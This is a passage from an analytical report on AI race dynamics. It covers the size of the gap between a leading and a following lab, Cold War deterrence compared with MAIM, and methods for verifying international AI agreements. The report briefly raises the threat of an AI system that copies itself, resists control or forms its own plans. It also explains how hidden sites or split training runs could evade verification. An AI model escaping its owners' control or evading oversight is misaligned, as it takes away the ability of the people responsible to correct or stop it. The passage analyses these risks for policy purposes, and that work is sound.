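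None of these models includes a rival. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power, and Ord suggests that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, but neither derives the claim from the equations. The models described earlier do include rivals, but Roussel and colleagues take the gap between the frontrunner and the laggard as given. Davidson's earlier work on whether one country could outgrow the world has two competing blocs but concerns economic output.

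### Generation time

Ord's main contribution is to consider how long each trip around the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so after four years the speed is infinite. This happens only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress may still be faster than exponential for a while, but the speed never becomes infinite, however much each generation improves on the last.

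Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but designing a better method of training takes months and replacing today's chipmaking machines takes decades. He sketches an explosion in four phases, and the sketch can easily be extended to include a rival that is always six months behind. The doubling times in this illustration are invented.

| Phase | Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
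|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 4 months | 2.8 times |
| AI takes over and the generation time falls | Falls from 4 months to 1 | Rises |
| The generation time reaches its minimum | 1 month | 64 times |
| Progress runs into a limit | Lengthens | Falls |

If both sides reach the same limit on AI capability, the lead disappears. Until then, the follower is in danger because the leader may be able to do something irreversible. But if the limit depends on chips or energy, the side with more of them keeps some of its advantage.

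Ord told Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. But he does not expect limits alone to make self-improvement safe. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### A follower that copies

A fixed lead is a convenient assumption, but real followers both do their own research and learn from the leader. A second illustration measures the gap in doublings and lets it change each year by

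leader's doublings − follower's own doublings − (diffusion rate × gap)

Diffusion covers everything the follower gets from the leader, including published papers, hired staff and stolen models. The further behind the follower is, the more there is to copy. If the leader makes 3 doublings a year, the follower makes 2 by its own work and the diffusion rate is 0.5, the gap settles at 2 doublings. At that gap, copying adds one doubling a year (0.5 × 2), which brings the follower's pace up to the leader's 3.

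| Leader's doublings a year | Follower's own doublings a year | Diffusion rate | Gap settles at | Lead settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 doublings (4 times) | 8 months |
| 12 | 8 | 0.5 | 8 doublings (256 times) | 8 months |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 doublings (4 times) | 2 months |
| 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 doublings (about a million times) | 20 months |

In the second row, research is four times faster on both sides while diffusion stays the same. This is the situation Kokotajlo fears, in which AI speeds up discovery but not leaks. The lead remains eight months, but the gap rises from 4 times to 256 times. In the third row, diffusion speeds up as much as research does, perhaps because AI agents are also good at copying, and the follower ends up fewer months behind than before. In the last row, only the leader's research accelerates, and copying cannot make up for it.

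The gap takes time to settle. If research suddenly became four times faster when the gap was fourfold, as in the second row, the gap would grow to about tenfold after six months and 21-fold after a year. A short takeoff might end long before the gap got near its settled level of 256-fold. The illustration also assumes that copying is gradual, but the theft of a single model could close most of the gap overnight.

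### The current gap between America and China

China's best models were about seven months behind America's on the ECI in August 2026, according to an analysis that the AI Futures Project cites. The project considers this close to *AI 2027*'s forecast of six months. The ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a seven-month gap is about nine points.

The project estimates that China has 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but says it does not have a good sense of the true figure. It did not try to grade its forecast for the largest Chinese company because it had too little data. A national share also overstates what any one laboratory can use. The project has not heard that China has consolidated its AI companies, as it does in *AI 2027*, and thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened. On these figures, China is close behind in models and much further behind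 in chips. If the chip shortage persists, whether because of American export controls or for other reasons, the seven-month gap is more likely to grow as research comes to depend on experiments.

The gap between released models can differ from the gap between the models laboratories use internally. Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. If American companies hold back their best models for six weeks and Chinese companies release theirs at once, a measured lead of seven months means an actual lead of about eight and a half. If Chinese companies hold theirs back longer than American companies do, the actual lead is shorter than the measured one. A six-week error changes the capability gap by a factor of only 1.3 if capability doubles every four months, but by a factor of 2.6 if it doubles every month.

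Benchmarks can also mislead in other ways. Distillation may raise a follower's scores more than its ability to build the next model, and a leader may be much further ahead in AI research than a general index shows. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because software and mathematics are easy to check, unlike messier work. A narrow lead in AI research might have little military value at first, but it would be the kind most likely to grow. Ho and Whitfill describe a version in which AI is doing AI research but has little effect on the wider economy, so progress speeds up before most of the world knows about it.

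### Whether the loop has started

AI already helps to build its successors. What matters for a runaway lead is whether it helps enough for the acceleration to sustain itself without more people or more chips. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

They set the return to research at 1, as described above. The last number is about 6.5, so each doubling of software efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the index. To keep the acceleration going, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double effective research, which works out to an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

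The best available figure is lower, at 9 per cent per point. It comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less and came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, whereas 15 per cent per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' productivity usually rises by more than total research output, since their labour is only one of the inputs.

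They also think the return per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 could hide a recent jump. The AI Futures Project reports that the speed-up in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The index usually rises about nine points in that time, which would make the gain 14 per cent per point, almost at the threshold. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. The project's correction for this is equivalent to spreading the gain over about a year of normal progress, which lowers the figure to about 8 per cent. The first survey result also came from a group selected for heavy use of Claude, so the two survey results are not strictly comparable.

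Other company figures show a clear direction but are hard to translate into research progress:

| Evidence cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code is not the same as more progress |
| Claude against Anthropic researchers on research decisions | Claude's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models | Choosing a next step is only part of research |
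| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to running AI coders | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI's starting share is unknown |
| METR's survey of technical workers | Reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times | Workers estimated their own gains |

Controlled studies have found smaller effects than surveys. An influential 2025 study found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, and that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months. He thinks fully automated coding would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times, which AI would reach in about 21 months if that trend continues.

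Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can widen the gap between leader and follower. At 9 per cent per point, each doubling of software efficiency leads to a little more than half of another doubling, which leads to about a third of a doubling, and so on. Suppose the leader has twice the follower's people and chips, and neither copies the other. The leader would eventually have about five times the follower's software efficiency, compared with twice without the loop. If the return is lower than 9 per cent, the loop widens the gap less.

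### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

| Measurement | Evidence for a growing gap | Evidence for a shrinking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per ECI point | Rises past about 15 per cent | Stays low, or falls as easy improvements run out |
| Generation time | Keeps falling | Stops falling at weeks or months |
| Dependence of research on experiments | High, and the leader has most of the chips | High, and the follower has as many chips |
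| Time the follower takes to reproduce an advance | Stays the same while research speeds up | Falls faster than research speeds up |
| Lead in months, including unreleased models | Lengthens | Shortens |

Laboratories could supply much of this information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how much of their technical progress comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on the last of these. A cheap substitute for an experiment would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

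Even good measurements might not settle the question. Ord shows that finite data can't confirm or rule out a runaway explosion without strong assumptions about what happens next, and that a small error reverses the forecast near the border between the two outcomes. How long followers take to reproduce an advance may be easier to establish, at least in hindsight and for published work. Neither Ord nor Cunningham and colleagues ask for this measurement, since their models have no followers, but in the copying illustration this delay matters as much as research speed.

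## How far Cold War deterrence carries over

A state that falls far behind in AI may still have nuclear weapons, which have so far protected weak states from much stronger ones. Nuclear deterrence was also the model for MAIM. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes nuclear deterrence theory as the richest body of strategic thought on questions such as escalation and mutual vulnerability, and expects it to remain useful for AI if people apply it with discernment. Its usefulness depends on whether a threat to sabotage AI works like a threat of nuclear retaliation, and on whether a state could still retaliate with nuclear weapons against one that has far better AI.

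### What made nuclear deterrence work

In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that owning nuclear weapons was not enough to deter an attack. A retaliatory force has to survive the enemy's first strike, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets despite the enemy's shelters. A bomber with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of these five stages has only a 33 per cent chance of passing them all.

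Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the weapons that get through matter so much because a nuclear missile can destroy a city while the enemy's army is still intact. Armies once had to defeat the enemy's forces before they could do great harm to its people. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy. Before the nuclear age, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined major power, but now it needs only a few weapons that can survive a first strike.

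Fearon compares this change to a move from wrestling to an auction. Size and skill decide a wrestling match. In a nuclear crisis, the side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends at least as much on how strongly each side cares. A country that used AI to build a vast economy and a superb army still could not safely invade a nuclear rival. But nuclear weapons give weaker protection to territory that the rival does not consider vital. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize such territory, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

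Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and when offensive and defensive weapons are visibly different. Missile submarines came close to meeting both conditions, because they made retaliation reliable and their early missiles were too inaccurate for much else. AI may meet neither condition. The same model can repair a country's own networks or break into another's, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

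### The comparison with MAIM

The table compares nuclear deterrence and MAIM with a third practice, the use of force to stop another state from acquiring nuclear weapons.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Stopping a nuclear weapons programme | AI deterrence under MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threat or attack is meant to prevent | Use of a weapon | Development of a weapon | Development of a capability |
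| When the response comes | After an attack | Before completion | Before completion |
| Survivability | Retaliatory forces must be able to survive | The programme must be vulnerable | The AI project must be vulnerable |
| Visibility | An attack is obvious | Large plants are visible, but a state can hide some work | Data centres are visible, but research progress is mostly hidden |
| Clarity of the threshold | High | Moderate: reactor fuel, bomb material or a test | Low: research becomes automated by degrees |
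| Speed of change | Years to decades | Years | Months, or weeks in a fast takeoff |
| Escape from the owner | Possible only through theft or unauthorised use | Theft of materials or designs | Theft, or a system that copies itself and resists control |

MAIM resembles MAD in that both rest on mutual vulnerability. Neither side can fully protect what it values, and each has a reason to avoid provoking the other. Much of what Schelling wrote about communication and restraint between enemies therefore applies to MAIM as well.

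MAD and MAIM, however, have opposite requirements for survivability. Under MAD, a state that protects its missiles makes the balance more stable, because its rival has less reason to launch a surprise attack. MAIM, by contrast, works only while data centres remain vulnerable.

Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from compellence, which makes an opponent do something or stop. A state making a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely for the other side to move, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, and the side that gives in does so in public. MAIM is a deterrent until a laboratory begins to automate its research. After that, the rival has to compel the laboratory to stop, which Schelling thought was usually harder than deterrence.

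The last row of the table has no Cold War equivalent. Rendall and colleagues observe that losing control of the weapon itself is a new danger in an arms race. An AI system might form plans of its own, which a nuclear warhead could not do. Two AI powers could therefore deter each other perfectly and still suffer a catastrophe if either lost control of its own system.

On most of these points, and in its methods, MAIM is closer to the prevention of a weapons programme than to MAD. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, notes that states have already used or considered nearly all the ways of attacking a rival's AI, from sabotage to missile strikes, against nuclear programmes. Past decisions about those programmes are therefore better evidence of what a threatened state would do than the record of MAD.

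### Three decisions about prevention

The United States let its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 end without attacking the Soviet Union, but the monopoly gave it only a limited advantage. As late as 1947 it had a few dozen bombs at most, and in 1949 an American military study, the Harmon report, concluded that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that American leaders also thought the public would not tolerate a first strike and did not want to be seen as the aggressor in another war. The case suggests that a leading power will hold back when stopping a rival from catching up would mean a long and destructive war, but it is weaker evidence about how a power that expects to win in a day would act.

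American intelligence also misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first one, but the Soviet Union tested it the following month. A president who relied on that estimate to plan a strike at the last moment would have acted years too late.

The United States came closer to acting against China. "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'", an article by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson in *International Security*, reconstructs the deliberations from declassified records. President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger, and his officials studied air strikes, sabotage and a raid by forces from Taiwan. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would join in or at least accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.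 A State Department study argued that the bomb would do little to change the balance of power, and that an attack might only delay it. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather see a Chinese test than start an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb a month later.

As with the Soviet bomb, the intelligence was poor. American analysts had expected China to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid aimed only at plutonium production would have failed. The case implies that even a much stronger state may not strike if it thinks it can tolerate the result. It gives reason to expect the same restraint over AI only if governments come to see a rival's superintelligence as they saw the Chinese bomb, as unwelcome but bearable. MAIM assumes they would see it as far worse.

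On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make bombs. Iraq had not yet loaded the fuel, and the Israeli government feared that a later attack would spread radioactive material over the city. Israel therefore had a clear deadline, a single target and an enemy with no nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, but Israel faced few other consequences. The benefit is disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme, although by a slower technical route. The case suggests that a threatened state may strike when it sees the danger as intolerable and the attack as low-risk.

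An American or Chinese government considering an attack on the other's AI would face conditions more like those of 1964 than those of 1981, and in some respects worse. There are many targets, a strike might only cause a delay, and the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that a government might still take that risk, as Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that an intelligence explosion was under way.

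In all three cases a state that was ahead considered attacking one that was behind. MAIM also requires the reverse, with a laggard attacking the leader. The Soviet Union was the laggard after 1945, and it responded with espionage and a bomb of its own. The TIME op-ed presents MAIM as a repeat of the move from an American nuclear monopoly to a balance, but the Soviet Union achieved that balance by catching up, without sabotaging the American programme. Mueller thinks China might similarly let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and try to put them to better use. If so, it would be counterproductive for China to attack the American project.

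Laggards do sometimes attack, however. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders saw the alternative as worse. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Ukraine destroyed Russian strategic bombers with cheap drones even though Moscow had warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had less to lose than a government at peace. Between the United States and China, the record makes covert, limited sabotage more plausible than open attack, although a government that believed it was about to lose everything might attack openly, as Japan did.

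### Could AI find, block or paralyse a nuclear force?

A laggard's nuclear weapons can protect it only if they remain usable. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities "counterforce", and one that destroys all of those forces a "splendid first strike". In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found a good chance that it would destroy every Russian long-range nuclear weapon. They warned that the age of MAD was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*.

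In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear forces survive mainly through hardening and concealment, and that technology is undermining both. They estimate that the chance of one warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened missile silo rose from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent in 2017. Two such warheads would have a 96 per cent chance if their failures were independent. Better sensors also make mobile weapons easier to find, and AI could make them easier still to find by searching the sensor data faster than human analysts can.

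Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined that possibility in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on the end of mutual assured destruction and discussed it with 80,000 Hours. They think AI will help attackers but probably won't end deterrence. A state could defeat a rival's deterrent by destroying its weapons, intercepting its missiles or disabling its command system, but they find serious obstacles to each.

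Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, radar hardly works under water, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites to find them. The defender could respond with decoys and jamming, or keep its submarines in waters it controls. Fearon mentions a suggestion to put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where an enemy navy couldn't reach them. But submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea.

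AI looks more useful against mobile missile launchers. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can process, and a program that narrowed the search area would reduce the number of warheads needed to cover it. But many of the countermeasures are cheap. A country can hang nets over roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

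Missile defence would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about half an hour. AI could improve the tracking and help tell warheads from decoys, but decoys often cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites talk of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop weapons delivered by other means, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

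Command systems are the most uncertain of the three, because nobody outside a few governments knows how well they would resist an AI-assisted cyberattack. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems. States can isolate the most important parts from other networks and keep backups that work differently. They can also arrange to retaliate after losing their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for a commander who concludes that the country has been destroyed.

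### Fearon's case that countermeasures would hold

Fearon argues more generally, about superintelligence as well as AGI, that a disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to succeed at almost the same moment, and that no one can rehearse it against the real target. An AI system could simulate the strike, but it would have little evidence about whether the simulations were accurate. The defender can also make some of its behaviour impossible to predict, even for a superintelligence, for example by having a commander choose a submarine's route by tossing coins in a sealed room. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally impossible. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

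Fearon concedes that an AI able to control the minds of a rival's commanders would defeat all of this. He considers such an AI fanciful, and objects that no policy can be shown to be better than another if people may assume AI has any power the laws of physics allow. Someone who expects superintelligence to be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond frogs may reply that humans are poor judges of what is fanciful.

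The argument also depends on the defender having time to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, sees a danger even without exotic inventions. In the version published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leader in AI could then build what it needs for a counterforce strike faster than a laggard could build countermeasures.

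Winter-Levy makes the same point by comparing how fast AI progress becomes military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the threatened state is vulnerable for a time. It would probably notice a rival filling the oceans with sensors, but might not notice a program that makes better use of data the rival already has. Armed forces are slow to adopt new technology, which delays the attacker too. Fearon's case is therefore strong if takeoff lasts years, but if it lasts months, the outcome depends more on how well each state prepared beforehand.

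### How many warheads would get through

Suppose that a state has 200 warheads. An attacker destroys 95 per cent of them before launch and intercepts half of the rest. Each warhead then has a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving (0.05 × 0.5), and the chance that at least one arrives is

1 − (1 − 0.025)^200 ≈ 0.99

On average, five warheads arrive. If the attacker destroys 99 per cent of the warheads and intercepts 90 per cent of the rest, each warhead has a 0.1 per cent chance of arriving, and the chance that at least one arrives falls to 18 per cent. The table also covers a larger arsenal and two other levels of performance.

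| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted | At least one arrives, of 200 | At least one arrives, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 50% | 63% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 18% | 45% |
| 99.95% | 90% | 1% | 3% |

Imperfect countermeasures can still be effective. If decoys reduce the interception rate from 90 to 50 per cent, the risk to the attacker rises from 18 to 63 per cent. Tripling the arsenal instead, with interception still at 90 per cent, raises the risk to 45 per cent.

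These figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others', which is unrealistic. If the 200 warheads are on ten submarines and each submarine has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the risk that any warhead gets through is about 10 per cent instead of 18. But each submarine that escapes carries 20 warheads, so any retaliation would probably be heavier.

The attacker's estimates may also be wrong for all the warheads at once. Suppose it believes it can destroy 99 per cent of them and intercept 90 per cent of the rest, but there is one chance in ten that the defender has fooled its sensors and the true figures are 95 and 50. The risk that at least one warhead gets through then rises from 18 to 26 per cent. Since no one can test the plan, a president would find it hard to rule out such an error.

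Whether any of these risks is acceptable is a political question. Winter-Levy writes that most academic theorists think a strike leaving 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, while supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If the supporters are right, AI could give a state some extra bargaining power long before it makes a splendid first strike possible, because a threat to escalate is more credible from a state that expects to lose less.

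### Why belief is enough to cause trouble

A state may act on a fear of being disarmed even if the fear is unfounded. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired US lieutenant general John Shanahan warns that AI systems able to locate missile submarines reliably could erode confidence in a state's ability to retaliate. If a rival falsely claimed to have such a system, the threatened government could not easily disprove the claim, because the rival would have reason to keep the evidence secret. In a crisis, both sides would then feel pressure to strike first.

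Fearon considers this kind of reciprocal fear a greater danger than a planned first strike. His remedy is to make retaliatory forces more robust. A worried state may do this by building more warheads and giving local commanders the power to launch. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument, adds that the state may also cut the number of steps needed to order a counterattack. Each measure makes retaliation more certain, but also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

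Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects the same fear to affect how states use AI in their own nuclear forces. A state that is confident it can retaliate can keep people in charge and wait for better evidence, while a less confident state may turn to automated early warning to save minutes. Such a system would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones, and its operators might trust it too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. A future officer who had learned to defer to an automated system might accept a similar false alarm as real.

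Doubt can also make states more cautious. Fearon suggests that if both sides fear hidden enemy software in their military systems, neither will be confident that a complicated attack would work. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems have been compromised, and both sides may then expect to win.

Horowitz thinks the danger of overconfidence is greatest when a technology is new and people tend to believe it works better than it does. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell the military power that AGI would bring, to avoid alarming its rivals. He admits that the government has little control over this, since AI companies attract investment by making such claims.

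## Whether rivals can observe each other and trust a promise

Exaggerated claims about AI would do less harm if rival governments could check them. A state that threatens to sabotage a bid for superintelligence has to notice the bid in time, and a state that agrees to pause has to know whether its rival has paused too. States making an agreement also need a reason to believe that a rival will keep its word after it has won, and observation can't supply one.

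### Why progress is hard to see

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data are harder to observe and may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to build than American frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. They learned of it because DeepSeek published the model, which a government seeking dominance would not do.

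A laboratory might also make a breakthrough and use it before a rival clearly understands it. Frontier model development in the United States is spread across at least a dozen laboratories, some with several sites. Arnold thinks China may find spying easier than the United States does, because security at American laboratories is lax. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but they work closely with their government and are probably harder to infiltrate.

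Spying can make matters worse. A spy who can see how far a project has progressed can often steal its secrets too, so the target can't tell monitoring from an attempt to catch up. The target also has a reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower.

Arnold describes two errors. In a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then starts sabotage that leads to retaliation. In a miss, the analysts overlook a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first. Since a state could lose everything from a miss, a frightened government may prefer to risk a false alarm. Its rival knows this and may strike first to avoid being attacked. The Modern War Institute questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise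 the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they do to MAIM's other critics, that the danger comes from the race itself. That doesn't show that MAIM would work, because a threat to sabotage a recursion depends on being able to notice one, whatever makes it hard to see. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect states to get better at seeing each other's progress, and describe recent research on verification as early but promising.

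### How often an alarm would be false

Even good analysts will raise mostly false alarms if the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any three-month period that a rival is secretly running a recursion. Analysts raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it is, and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such periods, 20 would include a recursion and 980 would not. The table shows the result for this standard of evidence and two stricter ones. All the rates are invented.

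| Evidence required | Recursions caught, of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| One stronger warning (catches 60%, false alarm rate 1%) | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Two independent warnings of the original kind | 16 | 2 | 87% |

A government that struck after a single warning would be wrong almost three times out of four. Over five years without any recursion, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two warnings would be much more reliable, but only if they are independent. Satellite images of a new building and customs records of chip imports may both come from the same harmless cloud project. A fast takeoff may also leave too little time to wait for a second warning.

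Even if an alarm is probably false, a government can be justified in questioning its rival or requesting an inspection, perhaps through a channel like the one the United States and China have agreed to set up for AI incidents. Its next step should depend on whether it can check the answer.

### What states could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into confirming that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that finding hidden sites is the task most likely to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least ready.

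| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began | Partly ready; registries and location checks need engineering work |
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Ready for large sites |
| Checks on declared training runs | Whether a data centre did what its owner claims | Undeclared sites | Needs research |
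| Inspections, whistleblowers and spies | Many kinds of cheating | Secrets shared by a few loyal people | Mostly ready |
| Hardware that enforces limits | That a chip cannot break certain rules | Older chips and successful tampering | Years away |

None of these methods directly measures algorithmic progress.

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They could later check its location by timing its reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away.

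Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Tracking will also become harder if chip production spreads, as China intends. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories as well as records from Taiwan.

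A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts. It fits in a fairly small building but needs cooling towers that normally stand beside much larger ones, so it looks odd from above. With 1,000 chips, its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip threshold for detection rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also can't rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

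Power records have a similar limit, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. Ansari found no published study of how often other work is mistaken for AI training in power monitoring, so there is no measured rate to compare with the 5 per cent false alarm rate in the earlier example.

To let inspectors check a declared training run, a developer could save copies of its model at regular points during training. Inspectors would then pick some of the intervals between copies at random, repeat the training for those intervals and compare the results. If the developer had faked 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 of them would expose it about 95 per cent of the time.

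A developer won't want to hand its model and data to a rival's inspectors. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recording the data that passes between chips and repeating some of the chips' work on two sets of computers, one trusted by each side. The two sides would then cross-check the results without freely releasing the underlying data. The design is meant to be quick to add to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a data centre's traffic without a processor that both sides must trust, though the recording is only raw evidence for later checks. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to evade such technical checks until there is much more research and testing.

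A developer can also split up a training run to avoid detection. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, an older language model, as 58 separate runs, each small enough to escape notice. Companies have trained fairly small models across continents over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether this can work for frontier models.

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that giving inspectors physical access can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready. A halt to a data center's computing is easier to check than a limit on it, because inspectors can confirm that the building has no power without knowing what its chips would have computed. But a complete halt also ends the ordinary AI services that run there.

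Inspectors can only visit sites they know about, so they rely partly on whistleblowers and spies to find the others. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 per cent chance a year of revealing it. With 300 people, there is a 95 per cent chance that someone will do so within a year, but with 50 the chance is about 40 per cent. Automated research could weaken this check when it matters most, because recursive self-improvement needs fewer researchers.

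### How algorithmic progress weakens the checks

How large a hidden site must be to pose a danger depends on how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a ceiling, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about three days to reach the lowest ceiling and about eight years to reach the highest.

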